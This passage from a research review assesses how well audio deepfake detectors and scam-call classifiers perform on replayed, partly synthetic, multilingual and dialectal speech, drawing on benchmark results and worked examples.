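Playing a fake through a loudspeaker and re-recording it adds acoustic traces of the loudspeaker, the room and the microphone. ARCAS caught 99.8% of fakes before replay but 57.6% after, while still accepting over 99% of replayed genuine speech. This affects any tool that picks up a call through its own microphone, such as an app on a second phone next to the first.

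### Short clips and partly synthetic calls

There is little direct evidence on how short a clip can be for a detector to judge it. Many detectors analyze a fixed four seconds of audio. *XMUspeech Systems for the ASVspoof 5 Challenge* (2025) reports that lengthening AASIST's input to the average length of the contest's clips alone cut the detection cost by 24%. If more speech helps that much, the few seconds of crying in the Korean calls are probably harder to judge than the sentences in most tests.

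The evidence on partly synthetic speech is much clearer. Selvarajan and colleagues ran ARCAS on two datasets in which software had replaced some words in real recordings, and grouped the results by how much of each clip was fake.

| Share of the clip that is fake | Caught, rewritten phrases | Caught, single-word edits |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 99.97% | – |
| 50% or more | 95.1% | 92.8% |
| 25–50% | 65.2% | 62.6% |
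| 10–25% | 26.7% | 24.6% |
| Under 10% | 4.0% | 2.4% |

A family-emergency call can easily fall in the bottom row. If a clone of a grandson's voice speaks for 20 seconds and a person posing as a lawyer speaks for the rest of a ten-minute call, only about 3% of the recording is synthetic. A detector that gives the whole call a single score would probably miss the cloned voice.

Scoring a call in short windows and raising an alarm if any of them looks fake increases the risk of false alarms. A ten-minute call contains 150 four-second windows. At a false-alarm rate of 1% per window, 78% of genuine calls would set off at least one alarm if the errors were independent. The real figure would be lower because the same voice and line produce every window, but it would still be well above 1%. AT-ADD's third-placed team also used overlapping windows, but each of its models took the median score, which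 works for a clip that is entirely real or fake but would hide a brief clone.

Some detectors built to find spliced speech have apparently learned to find clumsy editing instead. *HQ-MPSD* (Li, Alber and colleagues, 2025) tested two that were trained on an older dataset with noticeable marks at the joins. On new recordings with matched loudness and smoothed joins, their equal error rates (EERs) were 51% and 57%, no better than guessing. ARCAS caught 83% of the partial fakes in the same collection when the audio was clean, and 56% when it had both echo and background noise.

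### Fakes that people have actually circulated

Researchers choose the generators for laboratory fakes, but clips on social media can be made with any generator and often have music, edits and repeated compression. *ML-ITW* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2026) collected 28 hours of real and fake speech of 180 public figures, in 14 languages, from seven platforms. According to Selvarajan and colleagues' summary of the results, eleven academic detectors had equal error rates (EERs) between 40% and 50% on this collection. ARCAS had an EER of 11.05%, nearly eighty times its error rate on ASVspoof 5, and missed about one fake in five.

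Selvarajan and colleagues also cite Deepfake-Eval-2024, a collection of fakes that circulated in 2024. The best of eight commercial audio detectors was right 89% of the time on it. Neither collection consists of scam calls. Their clips are more like fake celebrity endorsements than phone calls in a cloned relative's voice, so the results show how detectors perform on uncontrolled material in general.

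### Why a low EER can hide a useless threshold

Researchers find the EER threshold only after a test, but an operator has to choose a threshold before using the detector. Zhou and Wang tested how much this matters by setting a threshold on one dataset and using it on another.

On ASVspoof 2019, a set of studio recordings, the detector had an equal error rate (EER) of 0.21% at a threshold of 4.97. On In-the-Wild, its EER was 11.2%, but at the ASVspoof threshold it flagged 78.7% of the genuine speech as fake and missed only 0.3% of the fakes.

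Genuine clips from the internet mostly scored higher than fake clips, as they should, but they scored much lower than genuine studio recordings, and most fell below the old threshold. The equal error rate (EER) depends only on how the clips rank against one another. If every score on the new dataset dropped by five points, the EER would stay the same, but the detector would flag many more genuine callers as fake. Zhou and Wang prove that any adjustment that preserves the order of the scores leaves the EER unchanged.

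In an extreme case, the ASVspoof 5 winner had the lowest EER in the contest, 2.59%, but an operator using the threshold that the organisers had fixed in advance would have caught no fakes. The team had submitted scores between 0 and 1, so every score was above the threshold, which was below zero. The organisers had not required calibrated scores, so this was not a failure of detection.

Zhou and Wang also tried to correct the shift without labelled data. Their most successful method treated the highest-scoring quarter of clips as real and the lowest-scoring quarter as fake, which cut false alarms on In-the-Wild from 78.7% to 47.3%. On another dataset, in which 96% of clips were fake, the same method accepted every fake. Most phone calls are real, so the method would probably make the opposite error and flag many honest callers.

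A phone company can do better by recording a few thousand known genuine calls and setting the threshold so that the detector flags only a small share of them. This controls false alarms on that line, but it doesn't measure how many clones get through. Changing the threshold also won't help catch fakes that the detector scores as clearly genuine. On the ML-ITW clips, half of the fakes that ARCAS missed had a "fake" score below 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1.

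### What helps, and by how much

Training on more and newer speech generators has produced some of the largest gains in detection. *SpeechFake* contains over three million fakes from 40 generation tools. Huang and colleagues trained the same XLS-R and AASIST design separately on ASVspoof 2019 and on the English and Chinese part of SpeechFake, then compared the equal error rates (EERs) on several test sets.

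| Test set | Trained on ASVspoof 2019 | Trained on *SpeechFake* |
|---|---|---|
| *SpeechFake* | 23.78% | 3.54% |
| CFAD (Chinese) | 20.53% | 12.39% |
| In-the-Wild | 10.07% | 2.01% |
| FakeOrReal | 6.18% | 6.00% |
| ASVspoof 2019 | 0.89% | 2.91% |

The In-the-Wild result is the most encouraging, because neither training set included those clips. The FakeOrReal result hardly changed. The new detector did worse on the old ASVspoof fakes, so developers should keep fakes from older generators in the training data when they update a detector.

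Simulating bad conditions during training also works, particularly for noise. Hong and colleagues added artificial distortions to their training clips, which cut the EER on noisy speech from 16.24% to 2.55% and slightly improved results on clean speech. *SONAR* reports that further training on narrow-bandwidth audio restores most of the accuracy lost on such audio.

Training a detector on codec-compressed audio can help with some codecs and hurt with others. In the codec paper, training with one neural codec lowered the average EER across seven such codecs on In-the-Wild from 23.5% to 19.2%, but raised the EER under ordinary compression at 12 kilobits per second from 25.1% to 27.0%. Developers of phone detectors should therefore simulate the codecs that phone networks use. Kim and colleagues instead retrained a codec to preserve the traces that detectors use, which cut the EER by up to 49.8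 percentage points at an extremely low data rate. Phone networks would have to adopt such a codec for it to help.

Selvarajan and colleagues quote results for a detector trained on replayed speech. Its equal error rate (EER) on replayed speech was 0.27% in familiar conditions and 11.86% when the speakers, generators and replay set-ups were new. Cui and colleagues tried to make detectors less dependent on fragile traces by disturbing selected frequency bands during training. Their system, which also included other changes, had an average EER of 1.51% across three datasets, including In-the-Wild.

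The value of regular retraining is harder to measure because it depends on which generators scammers adopt next. The *SpeechFake* comparison shows roughly how much a detector gains from training on 2025 data instead of 2019 data, but the 2025 dataset was also far larger. Hong and colleagues point out that new kinds of generator appear every month, while retraining can take months or years. Public datasets lag behind new generators, so a company should make its own fakes with each important new system and test its detector on them before retraining.

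## Do voice detectors work in languages and dialects they were not trained on?

Some do, but it isn't safe to assume so. A detector's equal error rate (EER) in an unseen language (one absent from its labelled training data) can be under 1% or above 40%. Language accounts for only part of this spread, because the voice generator and the source of the genuine recordings often change with it. Interpreting a result therefore requires knowing what the experiment held fixed.

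### New languages, familiar generators

Huang and colleagues ran one of the cleaner tests on the multilingual part of *SpeechFake*, which covers 46 languages. The genuine speech comes from Common Voice, a collection of volunteer recordings, and the fakes come from six speech generators. They trained two detectors on English and Chinese only, then tested them on all 46 languages with fakes from the same set of generators. One detector was AASIST alone, and the other was AASIST with the multilingual speech model XLS-R as its front end. The table shows their EERs.

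| Test language | AASIST alone | AASIST with XLS-R |
|---|---|---|
| English (in training) | 0.60% | 0.15% |
| Chinese (in training) | 3.48% | 0.29% |
| Korean | 3.46% | 0.03% |
| Spanish | 3.74% | 0.12% |
| Italian | 5.18% | 0.16% |
| Persian | 8.62% | 0.24% |
| Japanese | 8.95% | 0.22% |
| French | 9.70% | 0.42% |
| Hindi | 20.25% | 0.98% |
| 37 other languages combined | 4.93% | 0.23% |

The AASIST detector alone had an error rate more than thirty times as high in Hindi as in English. When it was combined with XLS-R, all of its error rates were below 1%. XLS-R's training on ordinary speech in many languages apparently stopped the detector from treating unfamiliar sounds as signs of synthesis.

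The benefit appeared only with long training. After 20 passes through the training data, the detector with XLS-R had an EER of 0.27% in English but 12.08% in French and 11.90% in Hindi. After 30 more passes through the same English and Chinese clips, the French and Hindi EERs were both below 1%. A developer who stops training once the English EER is low could therefore release a detector whose error rate is over forty times as high in French.

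This test was easier than real life in at least two ways. The genuine speech came from Common Voice in every language, so a detector could do well partly by learning how Common Voice recordings sound. The fakes in smaller languages were probably also less varied, since one generator, EdgeTTS, covers more languages than the other five. The lower variety may be why AASIST alone did better on the 37 smaller languages than on French or Hindi.

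Cui and colleagues also trained on English and Chinese, but built their detector on Whisper, a multilingual speech recogniser, instead of XLS-R. On *SpeechFake* clips in Spanish, French, Japanese, Italian and Korean, the detector's EER ranged from 3.91% to 5.65%, which is worse than XLS-R's best results but still usable for some purposes.

*HQ-MPSD* reports almost the opposite result, although Li and colleagues also held the generator and the type of recording fixed. They took genuine audiobook recordings in eight European languages and replaced a few segments in each with speech cloned by a single system, XTTSv2. They trained five detectors on English and tested them on the other seven languages. The detector with XLS-R had an EER of 0.59% in English and between 41% and 44% in the other languages, which is close to guessing. The EER of TDAM, a detector built specifically to find edited segments,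 rose from 0.29% to between 27% and 36%.

The detector that did worst in English, with an EER of 4.28%, did best in five of the seven new languages, with EERs between 22% and 29%. It used MFCCs, a compact hand-designed summary of the sound spectrum. Li and colleagues suggest that MFCCs work better across languages because they leave out fine phonetic detail, so the detector has less chance to learn patterns specific to English.

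One possible reason XLS-R rescued a detector in one experiment but not in the other is that most of each *HQ-MPSD* clip is genuine, which leaves few traces of synthesis to learn from. A detector may then rely on how English normally flows from one word to the next. Another possible reason is that Li and colleagues trained on one language, whereas Huang and colleagues trained on two very different ones. Neither team varied these factors separately. Similarity to English explains little here, because Dutch and German, its closest relatives in the test, were about as hard for the XLS-R detector as Polish.

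### Does it matter how different the languages are?

*Language Orthogonalization for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Audio Deepfake Detection* (Kim, Um and Kim, 2026) compares detection errors with the distance between languages. It covers three regional pairs of Asian languages: Hindi and Tamil, Thai and Vietnamese, and Indonesian and Malay. A program for identifying spoken languages turned each clip into 256 numbers, which the researchers averaged for each language. They measured the distance between two languages as the cosine distance between their averages.

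For all six pretrained speech models tested, errors rose as the test language got more distant from the training language. With XLS-R and a single training language, the equal error rate (EER) was 3.3% when the test language came from the same regional pair. It was 3.8% when one language came from the Thai–Vietnamese pair and the other from the Indonesian–Malay pair, and 11.7% when one came from South Asia and the other from South-East Asia.

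Distance in this sense has more to do with sound than ancestry. Hindi and Tamil are close by this measure, as are Thai and Vietnamese, though the languages in each pair belong to different families. Some of the measured distance may also come from differences in recording, such as the microphones used. *Bridging the SEA Gap* (Phukan, Girish and colleagues, 2026) reports that the genuine speech in the dataset Kim and colleagues used came from different collections for different languages, including a dialect collection for Thai.

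Phukan and colleagues built SEA-CF, a dataset in the same six languages. They made each fake by passing a genuine recording through a neural codec, which leaves the words and the speaker unchanged. Some newer speech generators also use such codecs. AASIST, trained on codec fakes in English and Chinese, had an EER of 6.76% on those two languages and 28.13% on SEA-CF.

Three of the same researchers led a similar study of twelve Indian languages, *Indic-CodecFake meets SATYAM* (Girish, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026). In that study, AASIST's EER rose from 10.13% on English codec fakes to 40.32% on Indian-language ones. Both papers attribute the worse performance mainly to the sounds and intonation of the new languages. But the genuine recordings also came from new collections, and the codecs may have differed. Some of the Malay speech in SEA-CF came from YouTube, so compression may have made genuine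 clips look fake.

A less quoted experiment by Girish and colleagues is more informative because it uses one collection and one set of codecs. When they trained AASIST on all twelve languages, its EER was 12.47%. When they trained it on six languages chosen at random and tested it on the other six, the EER was 26.74% on one split and 31.11% on the other. Training on Indo-European languages and testing on Dravidian ones gave 33.45%, and the reverse gave 38.73%. Testing on unseen languages roughly doubled the error rate, and testing on an unseen language family raised it further. But leaving out languages also meant training on fewer clips, so the effect of language itself is probably somewhat smaller.

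### Sixty-six languages, but no genuine speech

The broadest test is LRLspoof, which Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026) describe in *When Spoof Detectors Travel*. It contains 2,732 hours of synthetic speech in 66 languages, generated by 24 open-source text-to-speech systems. The researchers counted 45 of the languages as low-resource because Common Voice has less than 100 hours of scripted speech in each.

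They ran 11 publicly available detectors on these clips. For each detector, they took the EER threshold from a pool of six older test sets and kept it for every language. They then counted the share of fakes that the detector caught. Four of the detectors show how irregular the results were:

| Language | AASIST3 | DF-Arena 1B | DF-Arena 500M | Nes2Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93.3% | 87.1% | 40.0% | 5.8% |
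| Hindi | 98.2% | 93.7% | 6.6% | 0.1% |
| Korean | 51.7% | 85.7% | 98.5% | 1.8% |
| Russian | 55.0% | 99.5% | 93.2% | 13.7% |
| Swahili | 99.6% | 70.1% | 58.8% | 2.5% |
| Catalan | 92.1% | 16.4% | 66.3% | 0.01% |
| Chechen | 99.9% | 95.0% | 57.1% | 99.8% |
| Danish | 99.9% | 7.0% | 87.3% | 0.1% |
| Welsh | 0.2% | 29.5% | 12.9% | 97.3% |

Borodin and colleagues highlight the detector Nes2Net, which caught 0.01% of the fakes in Catalan and nearly all of those in Chechen. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of language, because the Catalan fakes came from two text-to-speech systems and the Chechen fakes from one.

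Danish and Welsh make a fairer comparison because one system, Piper, produced all the fakes in both. AASIST3 caught nearly all the Danish fakes and almost none of the Welsh ones, while Nes2Net did the reverse, so neither language is harder for detectors in general. However, the researchers used Piper's default voice for each language, so the Danish and Welsh clips also differ in apparent speaker and in the recordings Piper's developers used to build each voice. A detector's results on the Welsh clips might therefore reflect that particular voice rather than the language.

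As evidence that language affects detection, the researchers present the "most illustrative" language pairs. Sixty-six languages make 2,145 possible pairs. Only pairs that share a text-to-speech system can be compared fairly, but that still leaves many candidates, and with 11 detectors, anyone looking for large gaps will find some. The typical gap would be more useful to know than the largest.

A more basic problem is that LRLspoof contains no genuine speech, so a program that labelled every clip fake would score 100% in all 66 languages. AASIST3 had the highest average catch rate on LRLspoof, at 90%, but on the older test sets the same threshold caught only about 59% of fakes and flagged about 41% of genuine speech. The catch rate may have risen because the new fakes were easier to detect, or because nearly all the new material scored low, in which case genuine Chechen or Hindi speakers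 would have scored low too.

Borodin and colleagues had a good reason for leaving out genuine speech. If they had borrowed real recordings, a detector could have told the two collections apart by sound quality, even if it couldn't recognise a fake. A proper test would need genuine recordings that match the fakes in speaker, wording and recording conditions, which are expensive to make in 66 languages.

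The English results also show that language is not the only reason the detectors fail. Seven of the 11 detectors caught fewer than 14% of the English fakes, although five of the six older test sets are in English. Unfamiliar generators, and possibly the short clips, must explain much of that failure.

LRLspoof also does not show that detectors miss more fakes in low-resource languages. The paper reports that several detectors "degrade noticeably" there, but on average, 10 of the 11 caught a larger share of fakes in those languages than across all 66, and the eleventh caught only half a percentage point less. Speech generators for smaller languages may be cruder, which would make their fakes easier to catch. Another possibility is that detectors treat unfamiliar speech as fake, which would raise the catch rate but cause them to flag more honest callers.

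### Does more training data in a language help?

Xie and colleagues tested this using real and fake speech from the AT-ADD contest. They compared the top five systems in the 58 languages that had at least 20 real and 20 fake test clips, and counted how many clips in each language the contestants had been given for training and tuning. The correlation between that count and the average score was only 0.21, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

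| Clips available for training and tuning | Languages | Average of the top five | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 | 26 | 81.7% | 90.2% |
| 100–999 | 26 | 82.8% | – |
| 1,000 or more | 6 | 86.8% | 91.8% |

The scores are macro-F1, with each language in a group weighted equally. The winning system, WaveShield, scored only 1.7 points higher in the best-supplied languages than in the worst-supplied ones. The gap for the other four systems was between 3.5 and 7.5 points.

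The weak correlation probably understates the benefit of training data. A score from 40 clips is imprecise, so a detector that is right 85% of the time could easily score anywhere from 74% to 96%. That much noise would hide even a fairly strong relationship. The number of training clips is also a poor measure of what the systems had learned about a language, because all five used large pretrained speech models, and four used versions of XLS-R. A language with 50 training clips in the contest might have had thousands of hours of unlabelled speech in the pretraining.

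Huang and colleagues also found that a detector trained on a different language can outperform one trained on the language being tested. They trained one detector on the English part of *SpeechFake* and another on the Chinese part. The Chinese-trained detector had a lower EER on two English test sets: 0.99% against 5.28% on ASVspoof 2019, and 4.88% against 8.33% on FakeOrReal. The two training sets also used different generators, which may have mattered more than the language.

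### Why the results disagree

The experiments differ in how much they changed besides the language, and in how much variety the detector had met before the test.

| Test | Same source of genuine speech? | EER, training languages | EER, new languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SpeechFake*, AASIST alone | Yes | 0.6% and 3.5% | 3.5–20.3% |
| *SpeechFake*, with XLS-R | Yes | 0.15% and 0.29% | 0.03–0.98% |
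| *HQ-MPSD*, with XLS-R | Yes | 0.6% | 41–44% |
| Kim and colleagues, XLS-R, five training languages | No | – | 1.6% |
| Kim and colleagues, XLS-R, one training language | No | – | 11.6% |
| SEA-CF, AASIST alone | No | 6.8% | 28.1% |
| Indic-CodecFake, AASIST alone | No | 10.1% | 40.3% |

Apart from *HQ-MPSD*, the results are fairly consistent. Detectors without multilingual pretraining are much less accurate in new languages, especially when the recordings also differ from the training data. XLS-R reduces this drop, particularly after training on several languages. Partly synthetic speech may be an exception, or detectors may need training in more than one language to handle it.

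Much of the remaining conflict comes from how researchers count errors. An EER does not show whether the threshold shifts between languages, so a detector with a low EER in both English and Hindi could still flag many genuine Hindi speakers at the English threshold. Borodin and colleagues kept one threshold for all languages, which is closer to real use, but they could count only missed fakes. A full test would have to keep one threshold and count both missed fakes and genuine speakers flagged as fake in every language.

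### Dialects and accents

Speakers of one language can differ almost as much as speakers of two related languages, but most benchmarks treat them as a single group. Xie and colleagues merged regional varieties into their base language, so they would have grouped any speakers of Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic together. The Thai speech in SEA-CF comes from a dialect collection, but Phukan and colleagues report one overall result. LRLspoof contains no Arabic or Chinese, and Swahili is its only African language.

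Vietnamese has better coverage. For *VIETPRISM*, Hoang and Le (2026) collected 993 hours of genuine speech from YouTube videos, by 1,262 speakers in five dialect groups. They used four cloning systems to make fakes from reference samples of about nine seconds. Each fake has the same words and apparent speaker as a genuine clip, so a detector can't tell them apart by recognising the words or the speaker.

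They tested five detectors, all of which had some Vietnamese in their training data, and averaged the EERs over the four cloning systems.

| Detector | South | North | Central | Southwest | Overseas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DF-Arena 1B | 16.6% | 18.3% | 17.5% | 28.7% | 26.9% |
| DF-Arena 500M | 21.0% | 21.7% | 22.3% | 33.2% | 28.3% |
| AntiDeepfake XLS-R 2B | 13.7% | 14.4% | 13.1% | 14.4% | 13.4% |
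| AntiDeepfake wav2vec 2.0 Large | 31.2% | 32.0% | 33.3% | 35.5% | 14.2% |
| AntiDeepfake MMS 300M | 52.3% | 50.4% | 49.7% | 50.5% | 48.8% |
| *Number of speakers* | *547* | *568* | *78* | *30* | *39* |

The two DF-Arena detectors were clearly worse on southwestern and overseas speakers. But the wav2vec 2.0 detector was much better on overseas speakers than on any other group, so dialect didn't affect every detector in the same way. Central speakers make up only 2% of the recordings, yet the detectors weren't unusually inaccurate on them, so rarity doesn't explain the pattern. There were only 30 southwestern speakers, so a few poor recordings could account for part of the gap. Hoang and Le also mention the mix of speakers and uneven coverage by the cloning systems as possible causes.

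The XLS-R detector's average error rate is similar across dialects, mostly because each average combines very different results for four cloning systems. The detector made almost no errors on three of the systems but had an EER of 56% on the fourth, a commercial system called MiniMax. Those four results average about 14%, and any dialect would have a similar average if the detector was near-perfect on three systems and no better than chance on the other.

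The MMS detector had an EER of 99.99% on one cloning system, which means that it rated nearly every fake as more genuine than the real recordings. This may be because Hoang and Le ran the real speech through noise-removal software, which can leave traces that make a genuine voice look processed. If so, detectors may do better on untouched Vietnamese speech than they did here, and the differences between dialects may partly reflect how much noise the software had to remove.

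None of this shows how often a detector mislabels genuine speakers with a particular accent as fake, because Hoang and Le report only an EER for each dialect. If the same threshold were used for everyone, southwestern speakers might face more false alarms, more missed fakes, or both.

AT-ADD's results hint that detectors may struggle with genuine speech in dialects. Its top five systems did badly on real recordings from 3D-Speaker, which includes several Chinese dialects. But 3D-Speaker also includes recordings made on different devices and at different distances, and Xie and colleagues don't separate these factors, so the poor results could be due to distant microphones as much as to dialect.

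LRLspoof lists Australian English as a separate language, which allows a rough comparison of accents. DF-Arena 500M caught 98% of the Australian fakes but 40% of those labelled "English". Another detector, SLS, caught 0.2% of the Australian fakes and 11% of the "English" ones. The Australian clips all came from one text-to-speech system and the others from four, so these results are weak evidence about accent.

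An accent could bias a detector in either direction. Cloning systems often weaken regional and foreign accents, so a detector could learn to associate a strong accent with genuine speech and miss a clone that reproduces the accent well. Alternatively, if its training data included very few speakers with that accent, it could mistake their normal speech for cloned speech and flag them too often.

To find out, researchers need recordings of many genuine speakers of each language or dialect, made in the same way and judged at the same threshold. Reliably detecting a difference between a false-alarm rate of 1% in one group and 3% in another would take roughly 770 people in each group, and *VIETPRISM* has only 30 southwestern speakers.

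### Mixing two languages

Many people switch between languages within a conversation. Nearly half of the speech in *VIETPRISM*, by duration, mixes Vietnamese with English, though a mixed clip contains only about three English words on average, or 8% of its words.

When the fakes came from MiniMax, the DF-Arena detectors made more errors on mixed clips than on purely Vietnamese ones in the southern and southwestern dialects. The largest rise was 7.1 percentage points, for DF-Arena 500M. Hoang and Le did not see the same pattern with the three open-source cloning systems. They suggest that MiniMax joins the sounds of the two languages more smoothly, which hides traces that other systems leave where the language changes, but they did not test this.

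The finding comes from two closely related detectors, one generator, and a language pair that all the detectors had already been exposed to. It provides little evidence about how detectors handle Hindi mixed with English, or Arabic with French. But it suggests that testing each language separately may overestimate how well a detector will work for bilingual families.

### What reduces the errors

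Training on more varied languages seems to be the most reliable remedy. Kim and colleagues trained an XLS-R detector on two languages at a time and tested it on the other four. The average EER was 10.8% when both training languages came from the same region, and 3.0% when one came from South Asia and the other from South-East Asia. Choosing one from each region meant that no test language was very far from a training language.

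Their own method, language orthogonalization, tries to remove information about the language before the detector makes its decision. A pretrained speech model first turns each clip into a vector x of 2,048 numbers, which contains information about both the language and any traces of synthesis. The language-identification program turns the same clip into a vector g of 256 numbers. Using only genuine clips in the training languages, the researchers find a matrix W that predicts x from g as well as possible. With the vectors for all those clips stacked in the tables X and G, W is the matrix that minimises

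‖X − GW‖² + λ‖W‖²

The first term is the prediction error. The second keeps the numbers in W small, so that W doesn't fit accidental details of the training clips, and λ sets how strongly it does so. For a new clip, real or fake, the researchers subtract the part that the language predicts:

x′ = x − gW

The detector then works with x′. Because no fakes are used to calculate W, the method should leave most traces of synthesis in place. It also works for an unseen language, since g describes how a clip sounds and doesn't need a label such as "Thai".

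The correction reduced errors modestly on average. Across the six speech models, the mean EER fell from 4.1% to 3.7% with five training languages, and from 14.7% to 12.4% with one. XLS-R improved more, from 11.6% to 7.8% with one training language. When a detector was trained on two languages from the same region, the correction cut its EER from 10.8% to 6.4%. Training on one language from each region worked better even without the correction, with an EER of 3.0%, and adding the correction lowered that only to 2.9%.

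The method can also make detection worse when languages are already close. For XLS-R within the same regional pair, the EER rose from 3.3% to 4.1%, presumably because some of the information the researchers removed had been useful.

Training on labelled fakes in the target languages also helps. When Phukan and colleagues added SEA-CF to the training data, the EER of AASIST on that dataset fell from 28.1% to 15.7%. Its EER on English and Chinese rose from 6.8% to 8.2%, so a developer who adds languages should keep testing the original ones.

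Their own detector, GARUDA, combines Whisper with a model for recognising speakers. Its EER on SEA-CF was 8.3% after training on a quarter of the local data, 6.3% with three quarters, and 2.8% with all of it. The last quarter helped more than the previous two combined, which is odd and might not hold in another run. Even with only a quarter of the data, GARUDA did better than AASIST did with all of it.

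A stronger pretrained model can replace some of this local data. SATYAM, Girish and colleagues' detector, combines Whisper with a model trained to represent tone of voice. After training only on English codec fakes, it had an EER of 7.4% on the Indian languages, against 40.3% for AASIST. But it took about eight seconds to process a clip on a high-end graphics card, compared with 1.2 seconds for GARUDA. Both teams tested their own detectors on their own datasets, and codec fakes that keep the original words are simpler than a scam call.

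General-purpose audio chatbots did poorly on SEA-CF without further training. When Phukan and colleagues asked several of them whether each clip was real or fake, none was right more than 9% of the time. Most of the clips were fake, and the chatbots probably answered "real" almost every time. SeaLLMs-Audio, whose developers had adapted it to South-East Asian languages, was right only 6% of the time. Training it on labelled real and fake clips cut its EER from 92% to 10%.

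## Can software recognise a scam from what is said, in any language?

Software can recognise a blatant scam from its words. Large language models have done so almost perfectly on small collections of real Turkish and Chinese calls. They do far worse when the legitimate calls in a test resemble scams, as a real call from a bank's fraud department does. Most test calls are written by AI, and many are in Chinese, so there is little evidence for most other languages.

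### From a phone call to a verdict

A scam-script detector first uses speech recognition to transcribe the call as it happens. A classifier or language model then judges the text, once at the end or after each speaker's turn. The simplest classifiers give each word or short phrase a weight, learned from labelled calls, and add up the weights. A language model instead reads the whole conversation so far. In *It Warned Me Just at the Right Moment*, Shen, Luo and colleagues (2025) had five language models answer "FRAUD" or "SAFE" after every turn.

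*Vishing-Tactics-Bench* (Lee, Sul and colleagues, 2026) divides a scam call into six tactics: making contact, building trust (often by claiming authority), applying pressure, gathering information, directing the victim to move money, and isolating the victim from family, bank or police. No single tactic proves fraud, since hospitals call with urgent news and banks ask customers to confirm who they are. A caller who demands money and also discourages the victim from checking the story is much more suspicious.

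Because a scam-script detector ignores the sound of the voice, it can catch human scammers whom a voice-clone detector would not flag. The Dominican callers, for example, described an accident, mentioned a lawyer, pleaded for secrecy and demanded cash. In the Korean kidnapping calls, the crying at the start gives the detector almost nothing to transcribe until a man takes over.

### How one misheard phrase changes the verdict

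In a hypothetical case, a man in Delhi gets a call in Hindi mixed with English from someone posing as a police officer, on the pretext of a "digital arrest". According to *Different Cybercrimes and their Solution for Common People* (2024), callers in this scam make the victim seem involved in a crime, pose as investigators offering help, and order the victim to stay on video and follow instructions. In the hypothetical call, the "officer" forbids the man to tell his family and finally demands an immediate transfer through UPI, India's instant payment system.

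Suppose a very simple detector starts at −4, because most calls are honest, and adds points for four warning signs:

score = −4 + 1 (authority) + 1 (urgency) + 1 (secrecy) + 2.5 (payment) = 1.5

It converts the score to a probability:

probability of a scam = 1 / (1 + e^(−score)) = 82%

With a threshold of 50%, the man's phone warns him. But a speech recogniser trained mostly on formal Hindi might write "UPI" as a similar-sounding ordinary word, even if it got every other word right. The detector would then find no payment request, so the score would fall to −1 and the probability to 27%, and the man would get no warning.

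A speech recognition mistake can also cause a false alarm. If a real bank employee urgently tells a customer not to transfer any money, the detector counts only authority and urgency and gives a 12% probability of a scam. If the recogniser drops the word "not", the probability rises to 62%.

Real detectors use far more information than this. A language model can often work out a garbled word from its context, and scammers tend to repeat the payment request. A single error matters most when the decisive phrase occurs only once or contains a name that wasn't in the recogniser's training data.

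### Where the test calls come from

Researchers have few real scam calls to work with, because the recordings contain private conversations and evidence of crimes. Some use recordings that people have posted online. *An analysis of scam baiting calls* (2023), for example, extracts the stages of a scam from calls in which people deliberately keep scammers talking. These people know the call is a scam, so the conversations may differ from those with real victims.

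Eren, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Poster*, collected 50 scam calls and 50 honest ones in Turkish from YouTube. Shen and colleagues also used real Chinese calls from video platforms, along with AI-written ones.

The most widely used Chinese collection is *TeleAntiFraud-28k* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025). It combines transcripts of real calls, a language model's variations on those transcripts, and conversations between AI agents playing the caller and the target. Text-to-speech software produced all the audio, even for the transcripts of real calls. According to Lee and colleagues, only the fully synthetic parts are public.

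Two collections from Morocco add languages but no detector scores. *A Multilingual Behavioral Speech Dataset for Vishing and Social Engineering Detection* (Hmimou, Tabaa and colleagues, 2026) presents VISHGUARD, a set of calls in English, French and Modern Standard Arabic. *VISH-DARIJA-TTS* (Hmimou, Jabel and colleagues, 2026) covers Darija, the spoken Arabic of Morocco. Of its 1,700 scam dialogues, 886 involve fake bank support and 195 involve someone posing as a relative.

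Liu, Ma and colleagues (*TeleAntiFraud 2.0*, 2026) and Vo, Dinh and colleagues (*Before the Warning Comes Too Late*, 2026) also generated their own calls. The table compares the main collections. F1 scores, which the AT-ADD contest also used, reflect both missed scams and false alarms.

| Collection | Language | Calls | Origin | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eren and colleagues | Turkish | 100 | Real, from YouTube | F1 of 98–100% from transcripts |
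| Ma and colleagues | Chinese | 28,511 | Real transcripts and AI-written calls, all with synthetic voices | F1 of 15–79% without special training, 85% with it |
| Liu and colleagues | Chinese | 900 a month | AI-written | Accuracy of 67% at most for language and audio models |
| Vo and colleagues | English | 1,600 | Synthetic | F1 of 97%, from sound alone |
| VISHGUARD | English, French, Modern Standard Arabic | 3,000 | Researchers' scripts, synthetic voices | None reported |
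| VISH-DARIJA-TTS | Moroccan Darija | 3,400 | Synthetic | None reported |

Korean detectors have the longest record of published results. *Detecting Voice Phishing with Precision* (2025) reports that an early system was right less than 61% of the time, while a later one using KoBERT, a Korean language model, reached 99.6%. The 99.6% figure is impressive only if the honest conversations in the test were hard to tell from scams. There seem to be few published results of any kind for Hindi, Japanese, Spanish and Portuguese calls.

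### Why generated calls can flatter a detector

When researchers write both the scams and the honest calls, the two often differ in ways that have nothing to do with fraud. Length was one such difference in the English calls that Vo and colleagues used. With three training runs combined, a program given only each call's length ranked a random scam above a random honest call 86% of the time.

Hmimou and colleagues warn that the scam calls in VISHGUARD typically contain threats, urgency or claims of authority, while the honest calls generally don't. A detector could score well on VISHGUARD by learning to treat any pressure as a sign of fraud, but it would then flag a real tax office calling about a real deadline.

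A similar problem probably affects *TeleAntiFraud-28k*. A simple word-counting classifier that Liu and colleagues trained on transcripts from that collection scored 99.5%. In Ma and colleagues' tests, much more sophisticated language models scored between 15% and 79% without special training. The two studies averaged their scores slightly differently, but a gap this large suggests that the simple classifier learned how the collection was made rather than how to recognise fraud in general.

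Some of the language models' scores were also suspiciously low. Two of the models scored almost exactly what a program would get by calling everything a scam, about 36%. DeepSeek-V3's 15% was worse than giving the same answer every time, so it may reflect wrongly formatted answers as well as incorrect ones.

Liu and colleagues made a harder test by building scams and honest calls in pairs. An AI system uses a summary of a reported fraud to write one opening, which sets the caller, the recipient and the alarming news, and then writes several continuations. In a scam, the caller might push the recipient towards a sensitive action outside official channels, while in an honest call the caller keeps verification within them. The label depends only on what the caller does after the shared opening.

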